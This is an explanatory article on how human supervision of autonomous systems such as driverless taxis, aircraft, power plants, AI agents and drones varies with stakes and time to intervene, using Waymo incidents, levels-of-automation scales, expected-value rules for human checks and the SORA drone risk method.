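# Human Supervision of Autonomous Systems and How Operator Control Varies with Stakes

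## What supervising an autonomous machine involves

Human supervision of autonomous systems is the work of directing, checking and, when necessary, stopping machines that carry out tasks by themselves. Engineers studied it early on in power plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles. It now extends to drones, planetary rovers, factory robots, driverless taxis and AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. Supervisors set goals, approve plans, answer questions and watch, but they rarely steer the machine themselves. How closely they need to watch depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much time they would have to prevent it.

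On the morning of January 12, 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The taxi stopped and sent a worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" In an otherwise routine exchange, the worker wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove on past the bus, which Texas law forbids. There was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

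### What the person can do

The worker in Michigan was giving remote assistance, which means answering a machine's requests for information or suggesting an action from a distance while the machine controls its own movement. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a less dramatic case, in which traffic cones stand in an odd pattern at a construction site and the car sends a request to confirm which lane they close. The worker can look through the car's cameras, rewind the video and, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car's software checks the advice against its sensor data and may reject it.

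In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle in real time. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, avoids the common term "teleoperation" because the literature uses it inconsistently. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2023) defines remote assistance as excluding driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Delay matters far more to a remote driver than to someone giving remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026), a report on seven companies by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also notes that Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

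The line between advising a car and driving it is less clear in Austin than on paper. Every company told Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites the school bus as a reason for doubt. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the dispute over labels misses the point, and that what matters is whether the taxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. That seems right, since one wrong word from the worker in Michigan, who never touched the controls, was apparently enough to send the car past the bus.

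Sometimes the machine must wait for a person's approval before it acts, which is called having a human *in* the loop. Staff at May Mobility, another driverless-car company, can approve choices the car proposes that fall outside its pre-approved driving behavior, according to the company's letter to Markey. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts unless a person steps in. One level of control in a British code of practice for small autonomous vessels, reprinted in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), works this way. The vessel reports its planned action, and the operator has a certain time to object before it acts.

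People do not use these two phrases consistently either. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets standards for ships, classifies a timed veto as "human in the loop". A more dependable way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask whether the action goes ahead when the person does nothing. It does under a veto but not under approval, so an inattentive supervisor makes an approval system slow and leaves a veto system, in effect, unsupervised.

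Waymo's remote workers respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, as the company's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains. This depends heavily on the car's ability to detect that it needs help. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman points out that a car that is "driving confused without realizing it" sends no request.

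Finally, a person can review the machine's actions afterwards. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Markey that the trucking company Aurora records every remote assistance session and links it to the worker who handled it. Review can help prevent future errors but cannot undo the one being reviewed, so it suits actions whose harm is small or reversible and is a poor sole safeguard for others.

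### Supervisory control and its five tasks

Engineers use the term supervisory control for directing a machine by setting goals, approving plans, monitoring and intervening, while the machine carries out the task itself. The name comes from an analogy with managing people. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains that a manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results. The manager has to get involved less when the staff are more capable.

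Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five tasks:

- **Plan:** decide what the computer should control, and when to shut it down.
- **Instruct:** program those plans into the computer.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene:** break into the automatic control to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand.
- **Learn:** draw on the experience to plan better.

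A simple example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button. The operator monitors and intervenes but does almost no planning.

The tasks run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner loop, intervening and giving new instructions take longer, and the loop from learning back to planning is the slowest. The school bus case illustrates this slowest loop. In October 2025, US regulators opened an evaluation of Waymo cars passing school buses, and in December Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. The Austin car, which ran the same generation of software, passed its bus a month later. By then the correction to the fleet had taken months and was still not complete, whereas a remote worker's answer takes seconds.

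Sheridan and Hennessy also point out that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex system, and could not take it all in even if it were displayed. The machine therefore has to select what to show and raise an alert when something needs attention, which means the supervisor depends on the machine for evidence of the machine's own mistakes.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a machine. The version below follows *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a 2010 US Army review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini.

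| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes all decisions and takes all actions, without help |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
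| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person as necessary |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines |
| 10 | The computer makes all decisions, acts, and ignores the person |

Level 5 is the human in the loop and level 6 the human on the loop. The level at which control passes to the machine is debatable. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, a paper on autonomous ships, place it after level 6, since an operator who can veto an action still controls it. That is true in principle, but in practice people who watch automation instead of doing the task lose awareness and skill (the out-of-the-loop problem), and a veto is useful only if the operator is paying enough attention to know when to use it.

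All ten levels describe a choice of action, but a machine can also gather information, analyze it, and carry out the chosen action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates the automation of these four functions separately.

A drone inspecting a bridge for cracks might fly a preset route and take all the photographs itself, so automation of gathering is high. A program marks possible cracks, but an engineer also checks every picture, so automation of analysis is moderate. The program then proposes a closer pass under one girder and waits for the pilot's approval, which is level 5 automation of deciding. Once the pilot agrees, the drone flies the pass by itself, so automation of acting is high. If the wind then picks up, the software plans a return to base and gives the pilot ten seconds to cancel. This moves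 deciding to level 6 during the flight, without any change to the drone.

No single level describes this drone well, because several functions run at once, some under close human control and others not, and the mix changes with the phase of the mission. This is the main objection to describing any system by a single level. A single number also draws attention away from how the machine and its operator work together, and it implies that designers should aim for higher levels. Shipping authorities have accepted part of this objection. The National Academies report that the International Maritime Organization lets a ship operate at several degrees of autonomy during a single voyage, and that the British code warns that levels may differ between functions aboard the same vessel. Rødseth and Wennersberg would replace degrees of autonomy with a yes-or-no distinction, in which a ship's automation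 is autonomous only when the operator can safely stop paying attention under the current conditions.

The defense is that somebody still has to divide up the work, and the scales give designers a vocabulary for doing it. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model for exactly this purpose, as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. Chen and colleagues use the levels to look for a setting that keeps the operator's workload manageable but still demanding enough to hold attention. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, prints a table of levels too. The ship certifier Bureau Veritas goes function by function, in the manner of the four-part model. At its degree A2, the system gathers and analyzes the information and starts the action, while the authority to decide stays with a person. (Its two highest degrees look identical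 across all four functions. They differ in whether anyone tells the human what happened, which the four-part model doesn't capture.)

Wide use shows that designers find the levels handy, but there is weaker evidence that the levels predict how people will perform. The researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often differ from real-life observations. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. A level is probably best used to describe one function at one moment, since calling a whole drone "level 6" describes very little.

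### Stakes, time to intervene and safe states

None of these scales determines which level to choose. The choice depends largely on two quantities that people easily confuse, stakes and time to intervene. Stakes are how bad an error would be, judged by how severe the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can undo it. Time to intervene is the interval between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when someone can prevent the harm.

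The stakes and the time available to intervene need separate treatment, because high stakes are a reason to want a person in control, but too little time can make that control worthless. In two Waymo cases the potential victims were schoolchildren, so the stakes were similar. In Austin the car was standing still when it sent its question, and the worker could have taken longer to answer. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car traveling at 17 miles per hour braked and struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB reports that the remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, both after the collision. At that speed a car covers about 25 feet every second. Signals between Waymo's cars and its workers take a fraction of a second each way, but a complete answer takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter to Markey. Even a skilled and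 attentive remote worker could not have prevented that collision.

Rødseth and Wennersberg turn the timing into a test. Let T_MR be the longest time an operator needs to understand the situation and take over safely. Let T_DL be the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. The operator may turn to other work only while

T_DL > T_MR.

They cite experiments suggesting that seven seconds may be enough for a car driver to take over. They estimate that an operator in a shore control room would need less than a minute. If the crew is asleep on board and nobody ashore is on duty, taking over might require 20 minutes, so the ship's automation would have to detect problems that far ahead. They think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. A collision would be just as serious with the crew asleep,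 but letting them sleep is acceptable because the warning gives them enough time to take over.

If the warning comes too late or nobody responds to it, the machine needs a safe state, which is a condition it can enter by itself that limits harm, such as a halted robot arm or a parked car. If an Aurora truck requests help and gets no reply, it should make a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Once the truck is parked, a person can have minutes rather than seconds to think. The safe state does not improve the person's answer, as the stationary car in Austin showed.

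Stopping can also cause harm. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for it. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that requests far exceeded their usual volume from about 5 p.m. and that replies slowed. Some cars waiting at dark intersections added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service just before 6 p.m. Waiting for confirmation is a cautious choice for a single car, but many cars waiting at once can block streets that ambulances may need. The international vocabulary for autonomous ships seems to allow for the risk of stopping. Rødseth and Wennersberg note that it uses the term "fallback" state instead of the car industry's "minimal risk condition" because the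 state only has to keep the risk tolerable, and some risk usually remains.

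## Deciding how much control the operator should keep

A person should check a machine's action when the harm the check is likely to prevent outweighs the burden of checking. Applying this rule with numbers shows that a person is a poor safeguard for some of the most dangerous actions.

### Comparing a person with an automatic system

In its simplest form the problem is a choice between two detectors: should a person or an automatic system watch for a failure? Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare the two by expected value, the average result when each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Their method needs the probability that a failure occurs at all, the chances that the person and the automation each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If right decisions cost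 nothing, relying on either detector has an expected cost of

P·m·C_miss + (1 − P)·f·C_false,

where P is the probability of a failure, m the chance of missing it, and f the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. C_miss and C_false are the costs of those two mistakes.

Suppose that one pump start in a thousand goes wrong, and that a missed failure causes a loss of 1,000 and a needless shutdown a loss of 1. An operator who misses 20% of failures and needlessly shuts down 1% of normal starts causes an average loss of about 0.21 per start. An automatic detector that misses only 5% of failures but needlessly shuts down 10% of normal starts causes an average loss of about 0.15, so it is the better choice. If the loss from a needless shutdown rises to 5, the detector's average loss rises to about 0.55 and the operator's to only 0.25. The operator is then the better choice, even though both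 sets of error rates are unchanged.

### When a check pays

Supervision usually means adding a person to a machine rather than choosing between them. Let p be the probability that the machine's action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and c the cost of one check. Let d be the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor notices and stops. Without a check, the expected loss per action is p·L. With a check it is p·(1 − d)·L, plus c. The check therefore pays when

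p·d·L > c.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Under this condition, no single confidence score can serve as the cutoff for human review of every field, because a misread total does more harm than a misspelled description.

In this example, a machine errs once in a hundred actions (p = 0.01), each error causes a loss of 100, and each check costs 0.5. The table compares a good checker, who catches 90% of errors, with a weak one, who catches 15%.

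| Loss per error (L) | Catch rate (d) | Loss prevented per action | Cost per check | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 15.00 | 0.50 | 14.50 |
| 10,000, with delay costing 20 | 0.15 | 15.00 | 20.50 | −5.50 |
| 10,000, with delay costing 20 | 0.9 | 90.00 | 20.50 | 69.50 |

At low stakes, only the good checker is worth using. If the loss rises to 10,000, the weak checker is also worthwhile, unless delay adds 20 to the cost of each check. With that added cost, a checker must catch at least 20.5% of errors to break even.

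Checkers also block good actions by mistake. If b is the share of good actions that the checker blocks, G the cost of each such block and w the cost of delay, the full condition is

p·d·L > c + w + (1 − p)·b·G.

Suppose the good checker in the first row also blocks 5% of good actions, with a loss of 10 each time. That averages about 0.50 per action, which turns the gain of 0.40 into a small loss. About 85% of the blocks would be mistakes because good actions far outnumber bad ones, and that share would rise as the machine improves.

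The delay term is easy to underestimate because much of the delay falls on other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the value of a reviewer's time as the extra waiting that each minute of review imposes on everything else in the queue. The same check therefore causes more delay when the reviewer is busy, as Waymo's remote workers were during the San Francisco power failure.

A person's catch rate also depends on how long they look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. While the error rate stays above that level, a better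 machine saves the checker time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through, because a sensible checker spends less time looking as errors become rarer.

Checking less carefully is a mistake if the checker has the wrong idea of p. In the same example, if the machine errs often enough to need checking, someone who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but ends up 33.5 minutes worse off overall because of the extra errors. Lijo tested the effect on an AI reviewer, which checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but there is reason to expect something similar from people, who may have to do the checking while somebody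 else bears the loss from errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that clicking "approve" takes far less effort than reading and testing a change to a program, so a shallow review can be rational for a reviewer to whom the consequences feel remote.

The rule also treats actions as independent, so it recommends checking either every action of a given kind or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread through later unchecked actions. In its illustration, if the expected harm from an unchecked action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. If the expected harm is four-fifths of the review cost, the best policy is to review more than nine-tenths. Those shares depend on an assumed rate of spread, but the reason for reviewing some actions whose expected harm is below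 the cost of review holds more generally.

### Four combinations of stakes and time

Because the value of a check is a product, a check is worth little when d is close to zero, even if L is large. Higher stakes favor human control only if the person has time to act and can recognize the error. Stakes and time together give four combinations.

| | Enough time for a person to check | Too little time for a person to check |
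|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | A driverless taxi waits beside a school bus: ask a person who can see the evidence clearly | A combat aircraft is about to hit the ground: let the computer act if the pilot does not |
| **Low stakes** | An agency reviews food-aid payments: check the cases most likely to be wrong | Attackers flood a login page: block them automatically, for a limited period |

The remote worker for the Waymo taxi in Austin had enough time and still gave the wrong answer. With enough time, an operator can catch most errors but won't necessarily do so. The remedy in a case like this is therefore a clearer view of the bus or a second opinion, and probably not a faster reply.

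*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an aircraft collision avoidance system that first warns the pilot to pull up. The computer does nothing more if the pilot responds aggressively enough, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the maneuver. Requiring the pilot's approval would defeat the purpose, since a pilot who has lost consciousness or awareness of the ground can't give it.

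Errors in food-aid payments are low-stakes only in the sense that an agency can usually correct them later, and the stakes may be higher for a family that receives too little. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in SNAP, the main US food-aid program, and compares ordinary checks of risky categories with a combined approach that also uses AI to flag errors. When ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time, both approaches brought all 27 jurisdictions below the target threshold, but ordinary checks alone cost a median of 2.8 times as much. The advantage depends on the cost per check. Where both approaches reached the target, ordinary checks alone cost 8.0 times as much when a flag took two and a half minutes to review, and 4.2 times as much when it took ten.

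In the login attack, criminals try large numbers of stolen passwords faster than anyone could approve countermeasures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the software may take and within what limits, and that people audit a sample afterwards. A block that expires by itself suits this arrangement, because a customer locked out by mistake gets back in without anyone's help. The paper measures time pressure as the time available for the decision divided by the time a competent reviewer needs. When this ratio is below one, people cannot approve each action individually, so the choice is between letting the machine act within limits and not automating the action.

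A single decision can move from one column of the grid to the other within seconds. When an engine fails during takeoff, the pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue otherwise. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and begin to brake. Inagaki modeled this choice, accounting for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and losses from late or wrong decisions. Under his model, the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

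The same lives are at stake throughout the takeoff, so the change comes from the shrinking chance that a human will decide correctly and in time. Better displays can raise that chance. Inagaki suggests showing "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", which pilots have to interpret differently before and after V1. But in experiments Inagaki ran with Takae and Moray, better displays alone led to less accurate decisions than shifting authority between pilot and computer. This is evidence against the common aviation principle that a human must always have the final say.

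### Sharing decisions among designer, operator and computer

Designers make many of these choices long before an operator faces them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens propose that designers using their four-part model first ask how a given level of automation would affect human performance, then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions could be. These criteria correspond roughly to d, p and L. Inagaki reports that a committee of the US National Research Council recommended highly automated gathering and analysis of information for future air traffic control but, apart from certain decision aids, wanted controllers to keep making the decisions.

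The criteria can conflict. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the response to a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. The expected completion time was shortest when operators had a limited time to veto the computer's action (level 6), but their mental workload was lowest when the computer acted and then informed them (level 7). The better level depends on whether time or operator attention is scarcer.

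Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, argue that dividing decisions between operator and computer overlooks the designer, whose decisions are built into the software and the operators' training. When the time to react is too short or the consequences are too serious to rely on people, the designer should analyze the danger beforehand and build in an automatic response, such as a safety shutdown. The operators keep the plant running within the limits that this protection sets. In their view, high stakes are a reason to take a decision away from the operator, provided that the designer can foresee the event and specify a dependable response.

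Many events don't meet that condition. Designers can plan for a small or large coolant leak, but real faults vary far more than the planned categories, and some of the equipment in the plan may be out for maintenance. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore leave diagnosis to the operators and treat the designer's instructions as recommendations to adapt. They warn that fixed procedures risk giving "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events". In their proposal, the computer tests whether sensor readings are consistent, calculates mass and energy balances, and shows which functions have changed, and the operators then decide what matters most.

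They offer this as a design argument, without an experiment to show that operators would perform better. They also acknowledge that designers, who rarely trust their automatic protection systems completely, tell operators to watch the shutdown and intervene if it goes wrong. An operator who can intervene can also cancel a shutdown that is working properly, and these mistaken overrides are a major problem for safety assessments. Operators therefore need to know why the designer built the protection, as well as how to turn it off.

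### Whether anyone can undo the action

The loss L depends heavily on what people can do after an error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion for automation, because it "converts an error into a cost". In the earlier example, the weak checker faced a loss of 10,000 per error. If someone notices 99% of errors soon enough to undo them, at a cost of 50 each, the expected loss from an error falls to about 150. The weak checker then prevents a loss of only about 0.22 per action, which is less than the 0.5 that a check costs, so a dependable way to undo errors can make a mediocre reviewer unnecessary.

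Undoing an action dependably is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for the actions of AI agents, from R0 to R4. An R0 action only reads information. Someone can restore the earlier state exactly after an R1 action, and with only a limited, acceptable difference after an R2 action. Destructive changes within a closed system fall into R3 by default. R4 includes sending information to outsiders and any action the classifier does not recognize. By default, the classifier requests human approval for actions in R2 and above.

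A change can be exactly undone only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the person or system responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message may not meet the last condition, even if the sender has a perfect backup, because its readers still know what it said. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise judges an undo by its consequences rather than by whether the command worked, and calls for more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

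Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show that undoing an action can cause new damage. If a colleague edits a file after the agent does, restoring the saved copy erases the colleague's work. Dropping a database table to restore the original state also deletes any rows people have added since. The classes are also uncertain. When Sufi, with AI assistance, reviewed a sample of tools, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the project's own draft labels, partly because of different assumptions about who might observe a change. Reversibility also can't replace severity as a criterion, because an action can injure someone before anybody compensates for it, as when a patient goes without needed medicine and later gets a refund.

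### Rare disasters and irreversible losses

The rule is least dependable when p is tiny and L is enormous. Lonkar calculates that a system must complete about 2,995 independent test cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below one in a thousand. If an error would cost ten million, a rate of one in a thousand still means an expected loss of 10,000 per action. Because the test cases must be independent, a thousand invoices from one supplier provide much less evidence than a thousand from different suppliers.

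For a disaster that has never happened, both p and L are largely guesses. If the loss is ten million and the probability is between one in a million and one in ten thousand, the expected loss is anywhere from 10 to 1,000, so whether to pay 100 for a perfect check depends entirely on the guess. The catch rate is no more certain, because d is linked to p. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, argues that the more reliable automation becomes, the less able its overseers are to take over. The rule is still useful for finding which guess matters most, but the inputs are too uncertain to justify an answer to two decimal places.

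*Metis AI* (2026) raises a more basic objection to averaging. It argues that expected-value calculations give too little weight to irreversible harm because they treat a decision as a one-time calculation and neglect the options it closes off. It cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held in 1979 that catastrophic outcomes deserve disproportionate weight when nobody can reverse them. Including the value of lost options in L, where it belongs, answers part of this objection but not all of it. A 10% chance of losing 100 and a 0.01% chance of losing 100,000 have the same expected loss, but a small company can absorb the smaller loss many times and may not survive the larger one.

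Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Taken literally, this rule would justify almost any check, however burdensome. It also doesn't clearly identify the better option when waiting for a person could be as disastrous as acting, as in the case of the aircraft about to hit the ground.

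A more workable approach is to set firm limits before using expected value. Lonkar sets a maximum rate for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign. A system that might exceed any of these limits can't run without human review, however good its average score. For systems that pass, the operator can use expected value to decide how much to review.

Limits on single actions can still allow harm to build up. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent has to stop and request new authorization once the total reaches a limit set by its commander. This would catch a long series of partly irreversible actions that no reviewer would have stopped individually. It offers much less protection against one catastrophic action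 early in the mission, which would still need a person's approval beforehand.

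## How drone and weapons rules tie supervision to risk

Most people who supervise machines follow rules that specify how much supervision each kind of risk requires, rather than calculating an expected loss themselves. Civil drone regulators use scores and tables, in which the number of people a crash could hurt largely determines what an operator has to show about the crew, the procedures and the aircraft. Under the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, senior officials judge each new weapon without using scores, but some defenses against attacks that come too fast for people to respond to are exempt from this review.

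### Scoring a drone flight

JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones, wrote the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for assessing flights that are too risky for the simplest drone rules but don't need an aircraft certified like an airliner. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) sorts these flights into Specific Assurance and Integrity Levels (SAILs) I to VI and recommends safety objectives for each. *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, lays out the method in ten steps. In outline, the operator describes the flight, scores the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, combines the two scores into a SAIL, and gathers evidence that the operation meets that level's requirements.

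Suppose a company wants to inspect power lines with a drone that is one meter across, weighs 4 kilograms and flies at up to 25 meters per second (56 miles per hour). It will fly at 300 feet, out of the pilot's sight and away from airports and controlled airspace. One line crosses farmland with 20 people per square kilometer, and another crosses a town with 3,000 people per square kilometer.

**Ground risk.** CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* reproduces the scoring table. A one-meter drone at this speed scores 3 where fewer than 50 people live per square kilometer and 5 where fewer than 5,000 do, so the farm flight starts at 3 and the town flight at 5. Each tenfold increase in population density adds one point, as does each step up in size and speed, so a three-meter drone over the same town would score 6. If the operator keeps bystanders out of the area below, the one-meter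 drone scores 1.

Air risk classes run from a, for airspace where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to d, for areas such as those around major airports. Below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace, the class is b over the countryside and c over a town, where low-flying helicopters are more likely.

**Assurance level.** The operator looks up both scores in a single table, which DroneTalks' *Step 7 of the SORA methodology* explains for applicants.

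| Ground risk score | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

In the table, ground risk sets one minimum level, air risk sets another, and the flight gets the higher of the two. The farm flight is therefore level II and the town flight is level IV. A flight with a ground score above 7 falls outside SORA, and its operator must go through full certification.

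Behind the levels is a target of about one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* explains that JARUS chose its targets so that drones would pose no more risk to outsiders than crewed aircraft do, a risk that society seems to accept. In the underlying model, a level II operator loses control of the drone no more than about once in 100 flight hours, and a level IV operator no more than about once in 10,000. A crash in the town is about a hundred times as likely to kill someone, so the expected number of deaths per hour is the same for both flights:

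- Farmland: 1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000
- Town: 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The method keeps the product of probability and harm below a limit, regardless of what the precautions cost. In that respect it resembles the maximum error rates that Lonkar sets for financial software.

### What each level demands

A level determines how robustly the operator has to meet 17 safety objectives. At low robustness, the operator can usually just declare that it meets the objective. Medium robustness calls for supporting evidence, such as test results, and high robustness for an independent party to check that evidence. The safety gain itself also has to be larger at the higher grades. These objectives bear most directly on supervision:

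| Objective | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent operating organization | none | low | medium | high | high | high |
| Sound operating procedures | low | medium | high | high | high | high |
| Crew trained and fit for duty | low | low | medium | medium | high | high |
| Controls and displays that suit the crew | none | low | low | medium | medium | high |
| Automatic protection from pilot error | none | none | low | medium | high | high |
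| Design standard for essential parts | none | none | none | low | medium | high |

For the farm flight, the company can declare that its pilots have the right training, but it needs evidence that its procedures work. The drone doesn't need built-in protection against pilot mistakes. For the flight over the town, an independent party has to check the organization and its procedures, and the company needs evidence that its pilots are well trained and rested. The drone also has to stay within safe limits automatically when a pilot gives it a bad command.

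Procedures reach the highest grade at level III, while protection from pilot error reaches it only at level V. Regulators apparently start with what people do, which is easy to change, and add engineering as the stakes rise. More dangerous flights need better pilots but depend on them less, which is similar to what Rasmussen and Goodstein recommended for power plants.

SORA is unusual in stating how well a drone operation must avoid other aircraft. Whatever combination of pilot and equipment the operator uses, it should prevent at least about a third of the collisions that would otherwise happen in class b, two-thirds in class c and nine-tenths in class d. In class b, a pilot's command should take effect within five seconds, and the drone should be able to descend in less than a minute to about treetop height, where it is fairly safe from other aircraft.

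An operator can lower the scores by making the flight safer, but a lower score doesn't always lower the level. A parachute takes one point off the ground score if there is good evidence that it works, but the town flight would stay at level IV because of its air risk. Showing that few aircraft use this airspace could reduce the air risk to b, but without the parachute, the ground score of 5 would still require level IV. Both measures together lower the flight to III. If the company gets another point off because most people in the town are indoors, the flight drops to II, the same level as the farm flight. Operators therefore have a strong incentive to claim every reduction they can, and the regulator has to check that each one is real.

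### The UK version since October 2026

The UK has its own version of the method, UK SORA. The UK CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026) revised it on July 3, 2026, effective October 1. Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA* quotes the regulator as aiming to make assessments more consistent and reduce "avoidable findings", meaning objections that a better application would have prevented.

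The revision gives operators three ways to prove compliance, according to sUAS News' *Navigating UK SORA* (2026). For lower-risk requirements, they can sign a standard declaration. They can also agree on a test or analysis with the regulator beforehand, carry it out and declare the result, which the regulator may inspect later. The most demanding route is to submit all the evidence, such as flight logs and parachute tests, for full evaluation. The regulator is also a supervisor with limited time, and it spends most of it on the claims that matter most.

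The new guidance also makes it harder for operators to claim a lower risk because people are indoors. A drone that hits the ground with less than 175 joules of energy is generally assumed unable to break through a building. Between 175 and 7,000 joules, the operator has to analyze the roofs and walls in the area. A 4-kilogram drone falling at 25 meters per second carries 1,250 joules, so the company in the example would have to do this analysis rather than assume that the town's roofs would protect people.

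Another requirement covers drones that leave their permitted area, for instance by flying from farmland into a town. In lower-risk cases, the operator must show from the design that no probable single failure would take the drone beyond that area and the buffer around it. In higher-risk cases, the chance of an escape must be below one in 10,000 flight hours, or in some cases one in a million. A drone can meet this requirement with an independent system that ends the flight as soon as it crosses a digital boundary. The system acts without human approval, which suits a situation where the stakes are high and a person has too little time to check.

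It is harder to tell how well this works, because direct proof that control fails less than once in 10,000 hours, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 flight hours without a failure, and few operators of a new drone have that many. The failure rate assigned to "medium" training and "high" procedures therefore rests mostly on expert judgment. The UK CAA is working with JARUS on updated accident data, which should help. Even so, SORA's assumptions are explicit enough to test against accident data, which is an advantage over rules that only call for adequate supervision.

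### One pilot in the field or one coordinator for a fleet

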